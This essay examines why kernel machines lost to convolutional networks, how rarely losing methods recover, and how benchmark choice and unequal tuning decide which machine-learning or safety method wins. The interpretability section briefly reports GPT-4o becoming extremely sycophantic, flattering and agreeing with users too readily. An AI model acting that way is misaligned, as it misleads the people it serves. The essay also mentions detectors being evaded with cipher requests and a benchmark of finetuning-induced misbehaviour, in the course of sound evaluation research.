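The MNIST images take up about 24 MB, and their kernel matrix is 600 times as large. ImageNet has 20 times as many examples as MNIST, so its matrix is 400 times the size of MNIST's. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough, but that half still grows with the square of the number of examples. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't compare examples with one another. It stores the network's weights and processes a few examples at a time, so for a given network and image size, a pass through 1.2 million examples takes 20 times as long as a pass through 60,000.

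This calculation makes kernel methods look worse than they were. Researchers trained support vector machines on all of MNIST in the 1990s, on computers with far less than 14.4 GB of memory. Their algorithms adjusted a few of the weights α at a time and computed entries of the matrix as they needed them. This solved the memory problem, but according to Bengio and LeCun, the computing time of most algorithms of the day still grew at least as fast as the square of n.

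Approximations could reduce the time as well. In the Nyström method, which Williams and Seeger applied to kernel machines in 2001, a program compares each example with a limited set of landmark examples instead of with all the others. With 2,000 landmarks, the table for 1.2 million images shrinks from 5.76 TB to 9.6 GB. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with a fixed list of random functions whose dot products approximate it, then trained an ordinary linear classifier on those, which takes time proportional to n. Bengio and LeCun mention online algorithms, which process examples one by one, but point out that the number of support vectors still tends to grow with the data. Each support vector adds a term to f(x), so the classifier gets slower as it learns from more examples.

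Computing requirements alone therefore don't explain why kernel methods lost. One experiment separates them from accuracy quite well, because the researchers had enough computing power to run the kernel method. The experiment used NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), with 25 toys for training and the other 25 for testing. The harder version has cluttered backgrounds, a sixth category for images without a toy, and 291,600 training examples. The full kernel matrix would take 340 GB. Bengio and LeCun report that a support vector machine trained on all the examples, using a cluster of 64 processors, had an error of 43.3%, while a convolutional network had an error of 7.2%.

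### What an informed observer could have known by 2007

Bengio and LeCun explained such results by describing a Gaussian kernel machine as a kind of template matcher, which compares a new image as a whole with stored images. When a W slides sideways across an image, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times, once for each stroke. A U shifted by a few pixels may share fewer pixels with the original U than an O in the original position does. A template matcher therefore needs separate templates for many positions, sizes, angles and backgrounds.

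The number of operations grows quickly when these variations combine. Suppose an image has a million pixels and a small pattern, 5 by 5 pixels, can appear in any of 1,000 places. Matching a separate whole-image template for each place takes a billion operations, a million per template. A detector that covers only 25 pixels at a time needs 25,000 operations to check every place. If a second pattern can appear independently in any of 1,000 places, the template matcher needs a template for every combination of places, or a trillion operations in total, while two local detectors need 50,000.

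The chapter also proves that a Gaussian kernel machine with k templates can change its answer at most 2k times along any straight line through the space of inputs. If the right answer changes 19 times along some line, the machine needs at least 10 templates, however regular the pattern of changes is. The chapter proves a more extreme bound for parity, the task of telling whether a string of d zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A Gaussian machine whose templates are such strings and share one width σ needs at least 2^(d−1) templates. For 20 digits that is 524,288 templates, while a circuit with many layers can compute parity with 19 simple gates.

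These proofs show that one kind of kernel machine represents some functions very inefficiently, but not that object recognition is one of those functions. Bengio and LeCun concede that a simpler boundary might be close enough in practice. Even when a small deep circuit exists, training may not find it. Stochastic gradient descent, for example, is poor at learning parity. Much of the argument therefore depended on experiments.

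In the experiments, the support vector machine fell further behind the convolutional network as the tasks included more kinds of irrelevant variation, as the template argument predicts. On MNIST, where digits are centred and all about the same size, the standard support vector machine had about one and a half times the error of LeNet-5. On an easier version of NORB, with plain backgrounds and centred toys, it had about twice the error of a convolutional network, 11.6% against 6.0%. On the cluttered version, it had six times the error. The network also needed less computing time to train on the cluttered images. One pass through the data took about a twenty-fifth of the support vector machine's computing time and brought the network's error down to 16.4%.

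An observer in 2007 would have had reasons to be cautious about the comparison. LeCun had spent two decades on convolutional networks, and both methods were given raw pixels. Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that serious users of support vector machines usually designed features by hand first, and their survey leaves out such results. The NORB figures show that support vector machines learned poorly from raw pixels, but a fair test of the best available kernel system would have given it good features.

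*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007), a separate paper from the same year, challenged the main advantage claimed for convex training. It divides a classifier's avoidable error into three parts: error because no classifier of the chosen type fits the problem perfectly, error because the training examples are limited, and error because the algorithm stops before it reaches the exact optimum. On a small-scale problem, the shortage of examples is the main limit, and there is time to find the optimum exactly. A large-scale problem has more examples than the algorithm can process in the time available, so it is better to run a crude algorithm over many of them than a precise one that spends the time perfecting its fit to a few. Stochastic gradient descent is a very poor optimiser by the usual standards, but by this reasoning it is often the best way to learn from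 a lot of data.

This meant that the guarantee of an exact optimum, which had attracted people to support vector machines, mattered less as datasets grew. It did not show that neural networks would win, because stochastic gradient descent can also train a linear support vector machine, and the analysis does not establish which type of classifier fits images best. The paper also gained its reputation later, winning a prize for lasting influence at the same conference in 2018 (Facebook's *Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet win the Test of Time Award*, 2018).

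Someone who read both papers in 2007 could reasonably have predicted that convolutional networks would do better than kernel machines on large sets of images. LeCun (2006) had already listed handwriting, face detection and general object recognition as tasks where they did better. It would have been much harder to predict that deep networks would take over speech and language, because the evidence for deep networks without convolution was one year old and came mostly from MNIST. Neither paper gave a date for these advances. Bengio and LeCun were partly wrong about how deep networks would succeed. They had high hopes for training layers one at a time without labels, but the 2012 ImageNet winner didn't use this method.

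### Wide networks as kernel machines

Later theory made the contrast between the two methods less sharp. Bengio and LeCun already knew that a network with one hidden layer becomes a kernel machine as that layer grows infinitely wide, provided that training penalises large output weights. With enough hidden units, every feature the network might need is there from the start. LeCun wrote in his 2007 slides that "if your first layer is very large you don't need to train it". Only the output weights then need training, which is a convex problem.

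Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trace how researchers extended this idea. Neal showed in 1996 that an untrained network with one very wide layer and random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model defined by a kernel. Lee and colleagues extended the result to any number of layers in 2017. A year later Jacot and colleagues dealt with trained networks. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network's output is close to

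f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) lists how much the output changes with each weight at the start of training. This expression is linear in the weights. The entries of g(x) act as fixed features, and their dot product, K(x, z) = g(x)·g(z), is the neural tangent kernel. Arora and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under several further conditions, a wide enough trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method using this kernel.

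If real networks met these conditions, the neural networks that overtook kernel methods would themselves be kernel methods. The most doubtful condition is that the weights hardly change during training, which researchers call lazy training. Liu and colleagues tested the equivalence on artificial data with networks 10,000 units wide. The networks' typical error was about 0.2, while that of the matching kernels was mostly about 0.06. Adding a second hidden layer cut the networks' error by 7% but made almost no difference to most of the kernels. The networks and kernels were clearly not equivalent, but the researchers had generated the data from one of the kernels, which gave kernel methods an advantage, and the networks may not have finished training. The experiment is evidence that the theory describes practical networks badly, but it provides little evidence about which method is better.

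Liu and colleagues cite a more informative result from Chizat and colleagues (2019), who found that convolutional networks of the kind used in practice perform worse as they get closer to lazy training. Part of these networks' accuracy therefore seems to depend on their weights moving far enough during training to adapt the features to the task.

Bengio and LeCun's NORB experiments had supported the same conclusion twelve years earlier. They took the convolutional network that had reached 7.2% error on the cluttered images, removed its last layer, and trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the 100 numbers that fed into it. The error fell to 5.9%. The same type of support vector machine had an error of 43.3% when trained on the raw pixels, so most of its error on this task came from the features it was given.

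## What one comeback says about other losing methods

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who works on language and AI at Stanford, lists fields that people once dismissed as obscure and irrelevant. By his account, people took theoretical physics seriously only after the atomic bomb, number theory only once modern encryption depended on it, information theory only once digital communication arrived, and neural networks only recently. He offers the list to encourage interpretability researchers who are tired of hearing that their work leads nowhere. Having watched several unfashionable areas become central, he is reluctant to dismiss anything outright and would rather judge interpretability claim by claim.

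Others draw a similar lesson about research in general. *Headroom for AI development* gives the example of speech recognition, where researchers spent decades on one family of statistical models before deep learning replaced it.

Most of the fields in Potts's list were never losing to a rival method. Number theory, for example, had little use outside mathematics, but nothing else did the same job better. Only neural networks competed with another method on the same tasks, and even then, convolutional networks were never far behind on handwritten digits. So the list is good evidence that a field's reputation can be wrong, but weaker evidence about a method that scores below a baseline.

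### Survivorship bias

The list also contains only fields that recovered. Drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted, while ignoring those that didn't, is called survivorship bias. If 20 dismissed fields have recovered so far, the list would be the same whether people had dismissed 40 fields in total, half of which recovered, or 4,000, of which one in 200 did.

A single famous comeback, such as that of neural networks, is weak evidence of how common comebacks are. Suppose researchers have given up on 200 losing methods, and each had the same independent chance of recovering. If that chance was 20%, at least one comeback was practically certain. If it was only 1%, the probability of at least one was still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone undecided between the two rates should therefore hardly change their mind on learning that one method recovered.

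*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a method's track record should decide how much attention it gets, and lists interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when some of the network's layers had random values. But this list is selective too, since it contains only disappointments. Some of its entries are also recent, and a similar list from 2000 could have included neural networks, which succeeded later.

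### How often neglected work recovers

To calculate a recovery rate, we would need to count every losing method, including the forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have done this for machine learning. The largest related datasets are about scientific papers, some of which are "sleeping beauties" that get little attention for years and then a great deal. One example is a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, which researchers started citing heavily around 2007 because it was useful for making graphene.

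Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers on how closely they fit this pattern. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they divide the paper's shortfall below the line by its citations that year (or by 1 if it had none), then add up the results to get the score. A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 citations a year scores 90, while one that gets none for 20 years before the same peak scores 190. The graphite oxide paper scores 10,769.

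The scores vary continuously, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so the share of papers that count as sleeping beauties depends on an arbitrary cut-off. An early study by Anthony van Raan estimated this share at about 0.01%. In *From the vault*, Aghayeva interprets the 2015 results as implying a share at least 100 times as high.

A recovery rate has to be a share of neglected papers, so a share of all papers would not give us one even if researchers agreed on it. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, found that 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980 had few citations for five years and many over the next 15, but this is again a share of all papers. Lachance and Larivière, in *On the Citation Lifecycle of Papers with Delayed Recognition*, come closer to a recovery rate by studying 127,284 papers that received their first citation only after ten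 full years. Of these, 82 (0.06%) went on to collect more than 50 citations, compared with 11% of other papers. The true recovery rate is even lower, because they left out papers that nobody ever cited. Van Raan reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) that for papers with hardly any citations, the chance of later recognition falls steeply as the neglect gets longer.

These figures probably understate the chances of a losing method that still has advocates, because most uncited papers never had any. Citations also measure attention rather than performance. Much of the field was working on sparse autoencoders when they lost to probes. And a paper can become popular for reasons unrelated to its original claims. Ke and colleagues give the example of a 1977 study of a small social network. The study became popular about 30 years later because network scientists used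 its data to test their algorithms.

The results also depend on whether we count citations from papers or from patents. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the same score from both and found almost no correlation between the two (0.09). Some late success may also be luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references largely at random, and the simulation also produces sleeping beauties.

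Ke and colleagues found that among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This suggests that late success often comes from a new use in another field. If this also holds for methods, one that never beats its baseline at detecting harmful requests might still be useful for something else.

The estimate for technologies is much higher. *The Economist*, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, estimated in 2024 that six in ten technologies that fall from excitement into disillusionment do not rise again, so about four in ten do. But these technologies had all impressed people once, and to rise again they only had to become widely used, which is easier than overtaking a rival that is ahead. The available figures therefore range from less than 0.1% to about 40%, and none of them is about methods that lost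 to a baseline.

### Methods that have not come back

In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that needed much more computation. According to Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the statistical models won. Deep learning later displaced them and relied on human knowledge even less, so the knowledge-based approach fell further behind.

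Similarly, in 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Many researchers had been building programs around human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls them replying that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy. They were partly right, since programs that learn by playing against themselves later became important, but their own approach did not return. Capsule networks, which Hinton's group presented in 2017 with good results on MNIST, have not displaced convolutional networks either.

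Any of these methods could still recover, as Prout's idea about atomic weights did after 95 years. But they have not yet, even though their advocates had reasonable arguments at the time. The chess researchers' reply closely resembles the arguments people now make for losing safety methods.

### How much a sign of promise is worth

If comebacks are rare, a losing method needs some sign that sets it apart from the methods that never recover. We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much such a sign should change our minds. In an invented example, 5% of losing methods eventually win, and the sign appears in 40% of those winners and 10% of the others, making it four times as common among winners.

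- Of 1,000 losing methods, 50 eventually win, and 20 of those show the sign.
- The other 950 never win, and 95 of those show the sign.
- So 115 methods show the sign, and 20 of them win, which is about 17%.

The sign more than triples the method's chances, but the method will still probably fail. Its chances depend heavily on the base rate, the share of losing methods that eventually win. The same sign would raise the chance to only about 4% if the base rate were 1%, and to about 73% if it were 40%. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance from 17% to about 46%, but only if the two signs were independent among both winners and losers. The second sign adds less when both have a common cause, such as a talented team, as signs of promise often do.

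Before 2012, convolutional networks had three features that could be signs that a losing method will recover. Banks were paying for them, so they did at least one real job well. The computation needed to train them grew more slowly with the amount of data than it did for most kernel machines. Their advantage widened as images became more varied, which Bengio and LeCun had predicted in their argument about templates.

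The widening advantage seems the best of these signs. Many failed methods probably did well on some small task, but it should be much less common for a failed method to improve relative to its rival just where a specific theory predicts it, though this is a guess. To know whether a sign is four times as common among winners, someone would have to check how often it appeared in methods that failed. Signs are also easy to find in hindsight, because any winner differs from the losers in some way. It would be fairer to choose the sign first and then test it on methods that weren't used to choose it.

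Even with reliable signs of promise, we would miss some methods that later succeed. In 2006, fully connected networks often got worse when researchers added layers, so someone looking for a favourable trend would probably have given up on them.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay proposes a more general sign. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". When researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. He attributes this to computation getting cheaper, which makes far more of it available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

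On this view, a losing method is promising if it can use much more computation without needing more human knowledge. Sutton chose his examples (chess, Go, speech and vision) to illustrate the lesson, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. Support vector machines fit the lesson poorly, because they had less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks but still lost to them. Sutton allows for this by noting that modern vision systems keep convolution and a few other assumptions. The history therefore provides stronger support for using more computation and data than for leaving out human knowledge.

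According to Potts, sceptics who apply the lesson to interpretability argue that improvements based on understanding a network are highly customised, so simple methods will overtake them as computing power grows. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He was writing about what to build into AI systems, but if he is right, looking for a simple description of a finished system may be hopeless too.

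Potts replies that work based on interpretability need not be customised. His example is the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which needs a way to represent word order. Early versions used absolute positional encodings, which give each position in the text its own code. Researchers studied what the networks learned, identified the limits of this scheme and developed others that scaled better, which helped models handle much longer texts. Potts thinks no amount of scaling would have fixed the old scheme.

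This answers the general objection, since studying a network can clearly lead to methods that scale. But the example is about making models more capable, and Potts counts it as interpretability only in a broad sense. A method that inspects finished models should be judged by whether the human work grows with the model. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 DeepMind study where researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts performed worse. A method like this would be very hard to apply to everything a large model does.

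Sparse autoencoders look much better by this standard, because training needs no labels and a language model can describe the features. Probes need labelled examples for every property, but they still outperform sparse autoencoders. This result is consistent with Sutton's lesson, which predicts that general methods often lose at first. But that prediction also means a loss today can't count against a method that its advocates regard as general.

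Several groups now claim that their work fits the bitter lesson. *Scalable end to end interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, using a short list of concepts that people can inspect. It calls this approach the one "most aligned with the bitter lesson". Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes a similar claim for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. If almost every project can claim this, the claim doesn't help us choose between them. It would be more useful for researchers to hold the amount of human work fixed, increase the computation tenfold, and measure whether the method does better on new cases.

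### How image recognition differs from safety

Even a sign that worked for image recognition might not work for safety methods. Banks needed to read cheques whether or not neural networks were in fashion, so convolutional networks stayed in use while most researchers ignored them. Safety methods depend more on the enthusiasm of researchers and AI companies, which can change quickly. In *Methodological disaster zone*, notes to a song he released in June 2026, Potts recalls that people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as almost the same thing from about May 2024 to March 2025. He thinks the rush towards them was premature and the retreat too abrupt. Because sparse autoencoders received intense attention during that period, it is harder to blame their results on neglect.

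Potts also concedes that interpretability has no clear success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. Potts would, in Laudan's terms, accept the baseline and pursue the alternative. He writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term.

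Another difference is that handwritten digits did not get harder to read as computers improved. The same growth in computing power that might help a safety method also produces more capable models for it to oversee, so the method can improve every year and still fall behind them.

Image recognition also had no deadline. People would have benefited from having it earlier, but the wait until 2012 did no terrible harm. AI companies will not wait for oversight methods, and a method that made its comeback after 40 years would vindicate the science but protect no one in the meantime. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people cannot stop the progress of AI but can steer it. In his 2026 notes, Potts says that the researchers who turned away from fully reverse-engineering large models had given the goal only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400.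 But he agrees that concentrating on smaller successes seems much more effective if the purpose is safety.

Finally, image recognition had a measure of error that almost everyone accepted. People could easily agree on whether a photograph showed a dog, and a lower error rate on new photographs was close to what users wanted. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) credits benchmarking with preparing the way for deep learning. Potts says in his notes that a good benchmark score can win a hearing for an idea from outside the fashionable groups. In 2012, one competition result was enough to persuade most of the field. Interpretability has nothing comparable, and Goodfire complains that most proposed interpretability benchmarks measure proxies with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. Without an accepted measure, a safety method could overtake its baseline without anyone being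 able to show it convincingly.

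## How the choice of benchmark decides which method wins

Suppose a company compares its usual detector of harmful requests with a new one on four kinds of request. These invented scores are the percentage of requests each detector classifies correctly.

| Kind of request | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 82 | 85 |
| Fraud | 80 | 83 |
| Malware | 78 | 81 |
| Requests written in cipher | 92 | 67 |
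| Average of all four | 83 | 79 |
| Average without cipher | 80 | 83 |

The baseline wins by an average of four points across all four tasks, but the new method wins by an average of three if the company leaves out the cipher requests. The company could also reverse the result while keeping all four tasks. It could report the median score, which is 81 for the baseline and 82 for the new method, or a weighted average in which the cipher requests count for less than about 11% of the total.

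### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that choices like these help determine which methods a whole field regards as good. A method may seem better because it happens to suit the tests its field uses, and researchers may then give other methods less attention than they deserve.

The evidence comes from re-ranking models that are long out of date. One experiment took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one selection, and the selections produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

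Another experiment used Long Range Arena, which compares versions of the Transformer on long inputs. BigBird had the best average over five tasks, although it did not come first on any of them. Removing the task of tracing paths through an image put the ordinary Transformer first, and removing the task on nested lists instead put the Sparse Transformer first. BigBird stayed in the lead when either of the two text tasks was removed.

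How a benchmark combines scores also affects the ranking. On a few Atari video games, programs score far above people, and these games dominate the mean, so the mean and the median rank programs differently. AxBench uses a third option, the harmonic mean.

Researchers then reinforce these choices by expecting one another to use the same tests. Dehghani and colleagues looked at highly cited papers (more than 500 citations) on improving pretrained language models, and all of them reported scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks ask a model to relate two pieces of text, which suits Transformers. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that different but equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional language models instead.

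A benchmark also comes to favour the methods developed on it. For example, researchers working on GLUE found that they could raise scores on a smaller task by training on one of the large tasks first, and later researchers copied the trick. A new kind of method that cannot use such tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it is just as good at the underlying task. This is the best argument that advocates of an immature method can take from the benchmark lottery.

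The related worry that years of tuning against the same test data make scores meaningless seems less serious. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test data of several benchmarks. The scores rose, often by less than the variation from other sources of noise, and the rankings stayed essentially the same.

Choosing different tasks can change the winner when methods score closely, but it rarely helps a method that does badly on nearly all of them. When Dehghani and colleagues compared a smaller group of model designs on a sample of selections of SuperGLUE tasks, the winner changed often, but three of the designs never reached the top five.

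### How stable rankings are now

In image recognition, rankings of methods were very stable across benchmarks. Moritz Hardt points out in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the networks that did best on ImageNet also did best on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. So the ranking probably did not depend on the particular photographs in ImageNet.

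Hardt thinks this stability does not extend to language models, which researchers usually rank by combining many different tasks. He compares such a ranking to an election in which each task votes, and notes that more varied tasks make the result more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A ranks 1, 1 and 2, and model B ranks 2, 2 and 1, so A leads with 4 to B's 5. If two models are added that trail both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

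Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how fragile the popular Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking was by recalculating its six-test average for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, so the average in effect counted the same ability twice. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. A different model came first 38% of the time when they gave the six tests random weights, and 12% of the time when they kept the weights close to equal.

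*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark does not cancel out their errors, as it tends to do with random differences, because tasks in the same benchmark often share data sources and design choices. A stable ranking may also be wrong. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark were enough to closely reproduce a full ranking of AI agents, but it warns that this does not make the full ranking valid.

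The evidence from safety and security benchmarks is mixed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two tests that ask models to score software vulnerabilities. When the tests ranked the same ten models, they disagreed about the order of roughly a third of the pairs (Kendall's tau was 0.29).

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks models by how much finetuning on 13 datasets makes them misbehave. When any one dataset was removed, the new ranking still correlated with the original at 0.905 or higher. This check uses existing scores and needs no new experiments, so there is little reason to omit it.

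Few benchmarks offer enough evidence to decide between two methods with similar scores. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53% of the benchmark papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found that alignment benchmarks often try to measure things with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Safety researchers can therefore accept the same scores and still reasonably disagree about which method is safer.

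Benchmarks disagree partly because their rankings reflect how well each model was prepared for the test, as well as its ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after finetuning every model on the same data for each benchmark. Finetuning raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. If this also holds for safety methods, which nobody has shown, fewer losing methods will win on a different benchmark once researchers have prepared each method equally well.

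### Unequal tuning

Methods, like models, can be unequally prepared for a test. Most have settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights at each step. If a researcher tunes one method carefully and runs the other on default settings, the difference in their results may come from the tuning rather than the methods themselves.

One example is LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to selected layers. Researchers have published many variants and reported large gains over the original, such as 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

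They then tuned the original and nine variants separately, on models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. At their best settings, all ten performed within 1–2% of one another. The best learning rates differed widely, by a factor of ten between the original and a variant called PiSSA in one experiment. Comparing those two at a single learning rate would therefore favour whichever one the rate suited.

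Lee and colleagues also cite an older case involving the LSTM, a type of network once standard for language. Two published modifications had seemed to improve it because they were better tuned. When Melis and colleagues tuned every model fairly, the standard LSTM did best.

A larger survey suggests that weak baselines are common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items, such as molecules or web pages. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly below a result that another paper had already published for it. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the automatic collection may have matched some results that were not comparable, and a paper with many baselines is more likely to include a weak one. But some of the gaps were large. In 57.3% of the papers that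 used the Cornell dataset, the best known score for a plain neural network that ignores the links was higher than the score of every more elaborate method.

People who propose a method know it well and want it to succeed, so they tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals. Correcting unequal tuning therefore usually hurts the new method. Advocates of a losing safety method should hesitate before blaming the tuning, especially if they ran the comparison themselves, because the true gap may be wider than the reported one.

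The error can also favor the baseline when someone other than the new method's developers runs the test. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) tried a new training method at settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the old one, and rightly describes its results as a lower bound. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) tested methods meant to work without a hand-chosen learning rate. They did poorly at their published default settings and much better after a search for good ones, but still trailed slightly behind a baseline that had received similar tuning. Much of their initial shortfall therefore came from immature default settings.

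### One new method under several tests

Muon, the new training method in the vision experiment, is an unusually well-studied example of a method whose ranking depends on the test. It is an optimiser, a rule for using the calculated error to change a network's weights. The established optimiser for language models is AdamW.

Researchers had claimed that various new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the new optimisers. When they tuned AdamW and ten rivals thoroughly, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times on the largest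 models they tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the optimisers Muon and AdamW on small language and image models under different rules. When both trained on the same amount of data, Muon won all 20 paired comparisons. When both trained for the same amount of time, Muon won on images and AdamW won on language. AdamW's performance also dropped less when the researchers used a single randomly chosen setting without tuning.

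The result for equal training time may partly reflect immature software. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in these experiments, but Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra computation of such methods to less than 10%. Better software could therefore change which method wins without any change to the method itself.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after finetuning them for particular tasks instead of straight after their initial training. With enough initial training data, the models trained with AdamW again did better than those trained with Muon.

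All of these tests are reasonable for different users. A company short of data should care most about the first, and one short of time should care about the second. But Muon's advocates could not show that it is the better optimiser in general by choosing the test it wins.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces a redesigned version of Muon. In a comparison where the older version needed about 10% less data than AdamW, the new version needed 20–30% less, and its advantage grew with longer training. This improvement, in a setting where the older version had looked disappointing, is much stronger evidence of promise than a good result on a more favourable benchmark would have been.

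### When an appeal to a different benchmark is fair

Advocates of any losing method can say that it would win on different tasks, and they will often be right about some of them. Suppose a new method is three points worse than the baseline on average, and that this difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of five points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the new method wins on about 27% of tasks. If its advocates try ten unrelated tasks, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that it wins. The win may be real, but most methods that lose by this much could produce one too, so it is weak evidence that this method is promising.

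The choice of tasks can also produce a lucky win as well as an unlucky loss. In the opening example, leaving out the cipher requests turns the new method's four-point loss into a three-point win, but leaving out any of the other tasks widens the loss to more than six points. Someone who knows only that the result depended on which tasks were chosen should be less certain about the size of the gap, but has no reason to think that the choice hurt the new method rather than the baseline.

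Safety researchers have particular reason to be careful about their choice of benchmark, because they have few standard tests. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Researchers there choose their own datasets, ways of splitting them and measures of success, and the ranking of methods can change with the measure. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery", though they note that researchers may do it without realising. Where a field has no accepted benchmark, a new method is less likely to be judged by an unsuitable one, but its advocates are freer to choose a test that favours it.

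An appeal to a different benchmark deserves to be taken seriously if the new method's advocates do three things:

1. They name the task on which the method should win before anyone runs it.
2. They explain why that task matters.
3. They run the baseline on it with equal effort.

Naming the task in advance removes the advantage of searching for a favorable one. In the example above, a method has a 27% chance of winning on one task picked at random, and about a 7.5% chance of winning on two unrelated ones. One predicted win is therefore only modest evidence, but two are hard to dismiss as luck. The prediction is more convincing if it follows from how the method works, because a lucky guess gives no reason to expect another win.

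The second condition matters because a method can win fairly on a task that nobody needs. A company could reasonably leave ciphers out of the opening comparison if its system cannot read them, but leaving them out would be a serious mistake if it can, because people trying to evade a detector will use whatever it misses. Advocates of a safety method also have to explain why the task is a good proxy for overseeing more capable systems, which is harder than showing that the task matters today.

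Advocates are most likely to neglect the third condition. A baseline tuned for years on the old benchmark may not have been tuned at all on the new one, so moving to a new task can produce another weak baseline. *SORA* (2026), on training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs, reports spending at least as much time tuning many of its baselines as tuning its own method. Time is only one measure of effort, and the winner can change if effort is measured another way, such as by the number of settings tried or the computing power used. It is safer to invite people who prefer the baseline to tune it themselves.

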